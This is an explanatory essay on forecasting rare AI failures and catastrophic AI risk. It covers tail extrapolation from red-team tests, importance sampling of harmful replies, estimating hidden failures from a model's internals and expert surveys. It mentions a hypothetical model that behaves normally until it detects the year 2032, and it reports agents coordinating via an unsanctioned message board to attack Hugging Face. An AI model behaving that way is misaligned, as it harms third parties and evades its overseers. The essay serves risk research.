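| Queries | Score that one query exceeds | Its probability of revealing the password | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | -2.91 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
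| 1,000 | -2.63 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 10,000 | -2.34 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 1 million | -1.76 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |
| 1 billion | -0.90 | 1 in 12 | Forecast |

If the line holds, the model would reveal the password about 30 times in a billion queries. Nearly three quarters of these failures would come from queries that each had between a one in 60,000 and a one in 150 chance of revealing it. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the chance of at least one failure can be high even when no single query is likely to cause one.

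The forecast is sensitive to the slope α, which is 8 in this example. An estimate of α from ten values has a relative standard error of at least about a third. If the highest test score stays fixed, moving α by one standard error changes the forecast for a million queries from one in 340 to either one in 1,300 or one in 50, depending on the direction. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts depend on which queries are in the test, and list uncertainty estimates as future work.

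### The ten highest scores or all of them

Jones and colleagues compared this method with one that uses the whole test. The second method calculates the mean and standard deviation of all the scores and assumes they are normally distributed, which makes -ln p log-normal. Extreme value theory gives no basis for choosing between the methods, because the largest values of a normal distribution also have a Gumbel limit. Ordinary queries influence the forecast of extreme ones only in the second method.

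For the main comparison, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 subjects that a model should refuse to help with. Jones and colleagues divided these queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They used the test sets to forecast the highest p in each deployment, and measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. They also forecast the share of queries with p above a threshold and the chance of at least one failure.

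| Forecast quantity | Average error, ten highest scores | Average error, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p in deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

In the first row, the average error corresponds to a factor of about 47 for the Gumbel-tail method and 235 for the other method. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest p in 34% of cases, and the other method did so in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

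Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error in the first row by 0.68 for the Gumbel-tail method but by only 0.08 for the rival. The extra queries made the rival's estimates of the mean and standard deviation more precise, but those statistics predicted the largest scores poorly. The Gumbel-tail method needs enough test queries for the ten highest scores to lie in the tail. With only 100 test queries and 10,000 in deployment, it did slightly worse than the rival.

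An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still large, and it seems to come mostly from a minority of very bad forecasts. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

The Gumbel-tail method had a smaller advantage in a second set of tests, where models with different standing instructions answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When no test case had favoured the undesired answer, the average error in the probability was 0.14 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.18 for the rival method. On scores averaged over several questions, the two methods did about equally well.

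All the models in these experiments date from 2024, so the error rates may not apply to current ones. The simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. Jones and colleagues say that forecasting for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation. But on a logarithmic scale, going from 1,000 queries to a billion is three times as far as going from 1,000 to 100,000, so any bend in the tail could cause a larger forecast error.

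### Why the line can miss

According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the forecast requires assuming that the logarithm of the survival function stays nearly linear in the score out to the rarest queries in deployment, and that the test includes the kinds of query that produce the highest scores in deployment. Drawing the test queries from the same distribution as the deployment queries doesn't guarantee the second assumption, because a small sample can miss a rare kind of query.

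They split the error in the forecast of the highest deployment score into

forecast - actual = T + C - G,

plus a remainder that becomes negligible for some tails as the test grows.

T is noise from the random choice of test and deployment queries. Its distribution differs between models only in scale, and with ten scores its average is positive. The method treats the highest of M test scores as if one query in M + 1 exceeded it, but the average logarithm of its true rarity corresponds to about one in 1.8M. The method therefore treats the top scores as more common than they are, so the line predicts scores that are too high. This may be why Jones and colleagues found underestimates in only 34% of cases.

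C depends on the curvature of the tail. If the tail is thinner than an exponential, scores rise more slowly than the line and the forecast is too high. If it is heavier, the forecast is too low.

When a rare kind of query appears in deployment but not in the test, the resulting error always makes the forecast too low. Suppose one query in a million belongs to a kind that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 10,000 queries has a 1% chance of including one, while a deployment of a billion would contain about 1,000. If scores on common queries carry no information about this kind, no method of fitting those scores can predict its effect.

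Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat collection, with p as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest score among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment was only eight times as large as the test.

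Jones and colleagues' queries may have been easier to forecast because one model wrote all those on a given subject from the same instructions. Real users' queries are more varied, so a small test is more likely to miss a kind of query. The WildChat result is for one data set and one simple kind of failure, but it is a reason not to rely on the method's tendency to overestimate.

### Training a model to fail predictably

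Since the shape of the tail is a property of the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the simulated deployment, then adjust the model's parameters to reduce the forecast's squared error.

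A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one experiment without a safeguard against this, the forecasts' squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of revealing a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any part of an adjustment that would raise a risk score, but an adjustment aimed at one input can still raise the score of another.

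With this safeguard, training on the password task divided the squared error on new passwords by about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of nearly eight. Training the model only to lower its risk divided the squared error by less than 6, as did correcting the forecast without changing the model. In a second task, a simulated agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. Forecastability training divided the squared error by 14, and ordinary training for better performance divided it by 15. When Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected the forecasts afterwards, the factors were 52 with forecastability training and 26 with ordinary training.

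The password result is less useful in practice than the factor of 60 suggests. Both forecastability training and direct risk reduction lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude, and a developer hardly needs an accurate forecast of a risk that small. Forecasts matter more when training can't remove the risk. Schwarzer and Niekum's second version, which changes the model as little as possible, is closer to that situation. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 on a harder version of the password task and by a factor of 3.2 on the WildChat prompts, where it improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets. The WildChat improvement makes the typical error about 1.8 times smaller.

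Training on a risk score can also make the score less informative. The first word of a reply determines the score, so a model could avoid revealing the password there and reveal it later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this with 8,064 longer replies per model. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters. The method requires scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs during training, so it is most useful to a developer who will later need many forecasts from small tests.

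### Making failures common enough to count

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and correcting for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to the replies to a fixed query. They sample from an altered copy q of the model that fails more often. Each failing reply then counts in proportion to how likely the original model is to produce it:

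estimated p = average of [P(reply under the original) / P(reply under q)] × h,

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 replies, the altered copy fails half the time, and each failing reply is 5,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. A sample of 500 replies from the copy contains about 250 failures. Each has a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimated failure rate of the original is (250 × 1/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

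In practice, the weights vary, and their distribution can also have a heavy tail. If the altered copy rarely produces a kind of failure that the original produces more often, that failure gets a very large weight when it appears. Most samples will not include it, so their estimates will be too low, as with the average of any fat-tailed quantity. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the copy close to the original, for instance by mixing the two models' probabilities at each token.

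Researchers tested five open models on 313 requests that a model should refuse. When one model, Llama-3.1-8B, always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Estimates from importance sampling with 500 to 1,000 replies generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies.

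This comparison can't verify Angell and colleagues' smallest estimates, some of which are as low as five in a trillion. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 appears on average once in 10,000 replies, and the comparison left out requests that produced no failures.

They also found that a harmless-looking change of wording can matter more than any error in the estimate. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to provoke failures. For one request, the worst rewording raised the probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to a deployment in which people phrase the same request differently.

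Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the highest p among the other 70%. But the deployment was little more than twice as large as the test, and if they divided the set by individual wording, as their description suggests, versions of the same request appeared in both the test and the deployment. Forecasting under these conditions is much easier than forecasting for new subjects or for a deployment a million times as large as the test.

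### Random inputs instead of random replies

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a random input makes a model choose a particular token, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The model always chooses its most probable next token, so only the input is random. In their small models of one to four layers, importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolate from the distribution of the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing an input), and both did better than ordinary sampling.

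Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ranked the methods differently on the same models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and estimated a probability of zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real application. Without the correction, methods that work on the activations did better.

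Parulekar and Liu's own method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in a billion, for example, is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. The algorithm starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, generates variations of them, and repeats. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method was the best for two of the three model sizes and tied for best on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older activation method did best because it tends to overestimate.

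Even the true values in this comparison are uncertain, because they are estimated from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in that sample, so its measured frequency has a standard error of about half its value.

Another drawback of importance sampling is that it deliberately produces many failures, which may be dangerous even in a test if the failures are severe enough. Schwarzer and Niekum give this as their reason for preferring extrapolation.

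### Estimating the risk from inside the model

A search for failures can't find those that depend on conditions the tester can't reproduce. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of such a failure from the model's internal structure, without finding an input that causes it.

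Suppose a catastrophic output requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)^20, or 10^(-40). A sample of any practical size would almost certainly not contain such an event, but anyone who knows this structure can calculate its probability.

The calculation depends heavily on the features being independent. If one shared cause activates all 20 together, the probability is one in 100. The Alignment Research Center gives a simpler example, in which two layers of a network compute the same complicated yes-or-no function and the output shows whether their answers agree. The answers always agree, but a method that models one layer at a time treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. This is one reason the group considers layer-by-layer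 modelling fundamentally flawed.

According to the proposal itself, its methods had not yet surpassed importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu describe later work in which estimates based on a network's internal structure beat sampling, including for rare events, but only in networks with random weights and simple inputs. Accurate estimates for arbitrary networks are probably infeasible, because the general problem is at least as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient algorithm. The Alignment Research Center hopes only for estimates good enough to distinguish a model that sometimes deliberately causes harm from one that doesn't.

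### Changing users, new inputs and the size of the harm

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but users change over time and some look for weaknesses. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their highest scores, if the deployment is large enough. In their password task, testing only on the mildest kind of prompt and deploying on the others raised the squared error from 3.1 to 13.8. Training on the same mismatch largely removed the problem, but this requires samples of the new prompts, which nobody has for a kind of input that doesn't exist yet.

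Users also copy one another, but the formula for the chance of at least one failure multiplies probabilities as if they chose their queries independently. If one person finds a query with a 1% chance of causing a failure and shares it with 1,000 others, who each try it once, the expected number of failures from that query rises from 0.01 to about 10. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment with recent queries. This would help with gradual changes but might be too slow for a query that spreads within hours.

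Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, so their estimates don't cover the additional failures possible in longer interactions. They also used another model to judge which replies were harmful. If that model always classifies some kind of failure as harmless, the estimated probability excludes it, however many samples they draw.

The methods also estimate only whether or how often a defined failure occurs. As with floods, the expected loss depends on the tail of the distribution of harm per failure as well. Estimating that tail would require data on the damage past failures caused, which none of these experiments collected.

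## Forecasting AI events that could harm a society

The AI incidents recorded so far offer some evidence of how much damage AI failures could do to a whole society, and one argument holds that this evidence is too reassuring:

1. The harm from AI events has a fat tail.
2. The record of AI events is short.
3. In a short record of a fat-tailed quantity, the average is unreliable and usually too low.
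4. Forecasts based on past AI incidents therefore understate the risk.

The claim about averages follows from the mathematics of fat tails, but a sample average sometimes exceeds the true mean. So even if all the premises are true, a forecast from past incidents is likely, but not certain, to be too low. The argument is also about the average harm, not the probability of a harmful event.

### Are AI harms fat-tailed?

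The available data show that harm is concentrated, but not that it has a fat tail. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) applied Gini indices, which measure how unequally a total is distributed, to a collection of AI incidents kept by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Harms to the environment, infrastructure, property, physical safety and democracy were the most concentrated. But a log-normal distribution can be as concentrated as a power law, as the data on inventions showed.

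*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, argues that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. Its lead author works for an AI insurer. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false AI search results that it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families have since filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits. The report concludes that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if people make little effort to control the worst risks.

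However, rising records are weak evidence that the tail is changing. By one estimate, the number of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, which means it quadrupled over the two years. If incident sizes follow an unchanged power law with α = 1.5, quadrupling the number of incidents typically makes the largest one about 2.5 times as large.

### Crossing a threshold

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a mechanism that could produce a fat tail. A parameter r, such as the computing power used in training or the strength of an attack, varies at random. The AI system stays in a safe state and causes no loss while r is below a critical value r_c. If r exceeds r_c, the system jumps to another state and causes a loss Y that depends on the overshoot, d = r - r_c.

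Suppose that the loss grows with the overshoot, so that Y = d^k in suitable units, for some positive k. Then

P(Y > y) = P(d > y^(1/k)),

and the tail of the loss depends on the tail of r. If r follows a power law with exponent a, the loss has α = a/k. If r is normal, the loss never has a power-law tail. In Perrier's main example the new state grows as √d, so a loss proportional to the square of the state is proportional to d, and its tail is thin whenever the tail of r is.

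Suppose instead that the loss is greatest just past the threshold, so that Y = d^(-k). The loss then exceeds y only if d lies between 0 and y^(-1/k). For large y this interval is so narrow that the probability density f of r is nearly constant across it, which gives

P(Y > y) ≈ f(r_c)·y^(-1/k).

This is a power law with α = 1/k, even if r is normally distributed. But it holds only if the narrowest crossings do the most damage, and it is hard to think of an AI system for which that would be true.

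Perrier's theorem mixes these two cases. He writes P(Y > y) as the probability that r exceeds r_c by at least an offset. He states that this offset shrinks to zero as y grows, but the formula he derives for it grows with y. If it did shrink to zero, the probability of exceeding any loss, however large, would never fall below the probability of crossing the threshold, so the loss would be infinite with positive probability. He uses no data on AI harm, and gets a generalised Pareto tail only by assuming a suitable tail for r. The model therefore shows that a fat tail is possible but gives no reason to think one is more likely.

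### Shared models and correlated failures

Companies' dependence on the same few models is a more concrete reason to expect very large losses. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect many companies at once. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal study of this problem to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). They showed that a scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it and still make society worse off, because all the organisations make the same mistakes.

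Suppose 1,000 companies use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and the chance of 30 or more failures is about one in five million. Now suppose half of each company's risk comes from a model they all share, which has a one-in-200 chance per year of a defect that makes them all fail together. The expected loss is still about $10 million, but the chance of losing $1 billion is now one in 200.

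This loss can't exceed $1 billion, so its tail isn't fat. But ten years of data have a 95% chance of containing no shared failure, and in that case the average annual loss would be about $5 million, half the true mean. A short record can therefore understate the risk even when the tail isn't fat.

Using several providers may not solve the problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two less capable models from the same company. Having agents check one another also doesn't help much if they share blind spots. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that agreement between such agents can make a wrong answer look reliable.

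Agents can also influence one another while they work. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a METR report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 agents found one another on the board and about 700 joined the attack. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined. A forecaster who tests agents one at a time can't measure this dependence.

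### A short record of a changing technology

Trout and colleagues' index of incidents covers only 2023 to 2025, and they say the data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions.

The technology is also changing, a problem that a longer record wouldn't solve. Incidents per unit of use fell by an estimated 80% or so over the two years, as use grew much faster than incidents. Past incidents might therefore overstate the current risk per use. But if the average harm per incident rose more than fivefold over the same period, the harm per use still rose. Agents are improving so quickly that an insurer waiting for several years of claims will be pricing systems its customers no longer use.

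The longer record of other disasters shows that a fat tail alone doesn't make a catastrophe likely, though it doesn't settle how likely one is from AI. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% per year. Above that threshold, the frequency of events that kill at least a given share of humanity is roughly inversely proportional to that share, so α is near 1. Events that kill at least 10% of humanity should then happen at a rate of about 0.2% per year, which gives a 5% chance in 25 years.

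The tail exponent determines how fast the probability falls as events get larger, but the risk also depends on how common smaller events are. If AI accidents that killed 1,000 people happened once a decade and the tail had α = 1, an accident that killed 10% of humanity would happen about once in eight million years.

All the catastrophes on Steinhardt's list were epidemics, wars or famines. He takes this as evidence that technology in general doesn't raise the risk far above the historical rate, but argues that AI shares some features with the usual causes. For example, AI can copy itself like a pathogen, and AI systems may coordinate and seek power like armies. A forecaster who compares AI with other inventions will therefore start from a much lower rate than one who compares it with epidemics.

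### What experts forecast in 2026

Instead of averaging past incidents, forecasters can ask experts, who may take account of things that have never happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey conducted between 19 May and 10 June. Respondents to one question estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

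The two thresholds in this question are far apart. Even at $10 million per death, 50 deaths amount to $0.5 billion, 1/200 of the $100 billion threshold. The event could be a single train crash or a national disaster, so we can infer little about the expected harm from the 62%.

The survey also asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of people within five years. The experts answered separately for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The same institute asked about a catastrophe of this size in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and Hadshar describes the tournament's AI results. The table gives the median forecasts.

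| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts evidently didn't extend a familiar power law from small accidents to large ones. A catastrophe of this size would kill about 830 million people, some 17 million times as many as an event with 50 deaths. With α = 0.62, the estimate for pandemics, a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths by 2050 would imply about a one in 30,000 chance of an event with 830 million deaths. The median forecasts of 1% and 5% are hundreds of times higher. To match them, a single power law would need α between about 0.2 and 0.3, a much fatter tail than that of wars or pandemics. More plausibly, the experts think that a catastrophe would have causes that ordinary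 accidents lack, as Sornette's dragon kings do.

The experts' forecasts also don't always exceed the historical rate. At that rate, 0.2% per year, the chance of an event that kills 10% of humanity by 2100 is about 14%, without any contribution from AI. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave 15% for a catastrophe from any cause and attributed about two thirds of the risk to AI. That leaves roughly 5% for all other causes, which is less than the 14% implied by the historical rate. The experts may believe that the relative calm since the 1950s will last.

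### The MIT study

A second survey gave higher probabilities over a shorter period. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and judged that 18 of these risks each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies took no additional measures. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds.

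*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest probability, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. The 95% interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, measures only how much the panel's average might vary with a different sample of experts. Saeri and colleagues say the figures describe "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". With practical and cost-effective safeguards, the estimate for dangerous capabilities falls to 12%, but all 24 risks remain at 5% or more.

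In this study, a catastrophic outcome is one that causes, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the United States about $150 billion in today's money, and that COVID-19 cost it about $20 trillion. Both losses exceed the financial threshold, so both events would count as catastrophic, although COVID-19 cost more than 100 times as much.

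The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be calculated from the separate probabilities alone. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 85%. If one shared cause produced all 18 together, that chance would be only 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

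The two 2026 surveys are hard to reconcile. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a one-in-four chance that a major AI harm event, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031. Multiplying this by the 62% chance of such an event by 2050 gives about a 16% chance by 2031. The MIT panel gave a higher probability to a single risk by 2030, although its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times as high. The difference may come partly from intangible harms, which only the MIT study counts. That study also reports means instead of medians, and a few very high answers can raise a mean considerably.

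Whether the MIT study conflicts with the 2022 tournament depends on the assumed tail, because their forecasts are for different thresholds. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, 800 times the MIT study's. With α = 0.62, the larger event is about 60 times rarer, so a 21.5% chance of a million deaths corresponds to about a 0.4% chance of 800 million, close to the 0.35% that the tournament's experts gave. With α = 1.5, it corresponds to about 0.001%, a tenth of the superforecasters' figure. This comparison ignores the financial and intangible harms.

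A median can also hide strong disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and worked on the question together. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The ordinary average of the two is about 10%, while their geometric mean is about 1.5%.

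### Two tails that fit the same forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey also shows that an ordinary forecast gives little information about the tail. In 2025 the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime. Under rapid AI progress, the experts' median forecast for 2031 was $70 billion, and they gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

A log-normal distribution and a Pareto tail both fit these two numbers. The log-normal's upper quartile lies 0.674 standard deviations above its median on a logarithmic scale, so the standard deviation on that scale is s = ln(93/70)/0.674 = 0.42. For the Pareto tail, the probability of a higher value falls from one half at $70 billion to one quarter at $93 billion, so the tail exponent is α = ln 2/ln(93/70) = 2.44. The table compares the two distributions.

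| Losses in 2031 above | Log-normal | Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| $70 billion | 50% | 50% |
| $93 billion | 25% | 25% |
| $140 billion | 5% | 9% |
| $210 billion | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| $350 billion | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 100 |
| $700 billion | 2 in 100 million | 2 in 1,000 |

At ten times the median, the probabilities differ by a factor of about 80,000. Outcomes above $700 billion add about $2.2 billion to the expected loss under the Pareto tail and about $17,000 under the log-normal. The gap is this large even though the Pareto tail here has finite variance.

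Actual losses may follow neither of the example's distributions. The FBI's total adds up many separate frauds, whose individual variation would largely cancel out. A fat tail in the total would have to come from something the frauds share, such as unexpectedly fast growth, or from one enormous attack.

Asking the experts what loss has a 1% chance of being exceeded would help to show whether they have a log-normal or a Pareto tail in mind. That loss is $186 billion under the log-normal and $348 billion under the Pareto tail.

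### How earlier forecasts of AI turned out

Forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record, and their largest errors have tended to be underestimates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for 2025 with results on five benchmarks. The forecasts were about right on two and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters hadn't extended existing trends and that many had overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores.

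Forecasters in the 2022 tournament did worse on one prominent question. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a later report by the organisers, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave about 9%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. One miss isn't enough to discredit the method, but *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the same institute's report on its new panel, concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

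Errors in forecasts of AI progress lead to errors in forecasts of harm. If a forecaster gives slow progress an 80% chance and rapid progress 20%, the experts' medians imply a 3.6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If the forecaster reverses those weights, the implied chance rises to 8.4%.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe have hardly been tested, and the next few years won't test them much. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, both the superforecasters who said 0.01% and the experts who said 0.35% will have been right to expect none. The probability of this outcome is 99.99% under the first forecast and 99.65% under the second, so it would shift the odds between them by only about 0.3%. Tetlock and colleagues had already conceded in their exchange with Taleb that nobody had tested whether forecasting skill extends to very rare events.

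The tournament's organisers tried to get around this with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other forecasters will say. Within both groups, people with higher scores gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk. Hadshar cautions that there is too little evidence to say whether these scores predict accuracy over decades. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

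### Causal models in place of data

A forecaster with no record of disasters can instead model how one would happen. Trout and colleagues note that insurers were pricing the risks of nuclear power remarkably accurately by the 1970s, despite having very little data. But engineers had designed the reactors and could analyse how each part might fail, whereas nobody can yet do this for a large AI model. American law also capped the liability of nuclear operators, so insurers didn't have to estimate the far tail of the losses.

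Causal models are most useful when the event is far larger than anything on record. In a 2026 report on cyberattacks against the American power grid, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a catastrophic attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Under a power law, such an attack would be 10,000 times rarer than the worst recorded one if α = 1, but only 250 times rarer if α = 0.6. A model of what attackers would need to do and how the grid's operators would respond at least draws on relevant knowledge.

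A causal model still needs a distribution for the size of the loss. *Dark Speculation* (2025) separates the number of catastrophic events from the loss in each one, and its simplest version assumes that losses follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), Perrier suggests starting with a known distribution from a similar technology without AI, such as mechanical warehouse robots, and adding a small probability ε of an extreme failure with a heavy-tailed loss.

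Suppose that ordinary failures cost $1 million on average, that one failure in 1,000 is extreme (ε = 0.001), and that the costs of extreme failures follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $100 million. The extreme failures add $0.15 million to the average cost of a failure if α = 3, $0.3 million if α = 1.5 and $1.1 million if α = 1.1. Perrier proposes that experts choose both ε and the shape of the tail, and update them as data arrive. But there is a 37% chance that 1,000 failures would include no extreme ones, and even several thousand would include too few to estimate α, so the expected loss would depend mainly on the experts' choices for a long time.

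### Multiplying uncertain steps

Many causal models of AI catastrophe multiply the probabilities of a series of steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, estimated a 65% chance that by 2070 people would develop advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically, an 80% chance of strong incentives to use them, a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and a 65% chance that some of the unsafe ones would seek power in ways that do great damage. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the four gives 14%, and including two further steps gives a probability of about 5% for an existential catastrophe.

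Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that such calculations are misleading because each step is very uncertain. He asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, for the probabilities of six similar steps, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. When he instead treated each step as a range of possible values, his best estimate fell to 1.6%, and he concluded that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

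A smaller example shows why the two figures differ. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others.

| Steps with a probability of 90% | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The mean risk is 12.5%, the same as 50% × 50% × 50%. But seven of the eight equally likely combinations have a lower risk, and the geometric mean of all eight is 2.7%. Nearly three quarters of the mean comes from the one combination in which every step is likely.

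Bates is therefore right that the typical case can be much safer than the mean suggests. But his 1.6% is not the probability of a catastrophe. When the steps are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so uncertainty about each step leaves the 18.7% unchanged. Someone who has to give a single probability in the three-step example without knowing which case is true gets the best expected Brier score by saying 12.5%. Bates's recommendation to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low is more useful, because an average of the two describes neither case well.

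The result also depends on the steps being independent. If one underlying fact, such as how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, made all three steps 90% likely or all three 10% likely, the mean risk would be 36.5%, almost three times as high. Multiplying the average probabilities would then underestimate the risk. Bates acknowledges that his results hold only under specific assumptions about the structure of the risk. He considers only one route to catastrophe, an out-of-control AI that permanently disempowers humanity, so any other route would add to the total risk.

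## Making decisions when the expected loss cannot be estimated

Cost-benefit analysis favours a safety measure if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. This method fails when the expected loss is infinite, because halving the probability of every large loss and cutting it by 1% both save an infinite amount. Both measures therefore pass at any price, and the analysis cannot rank them.

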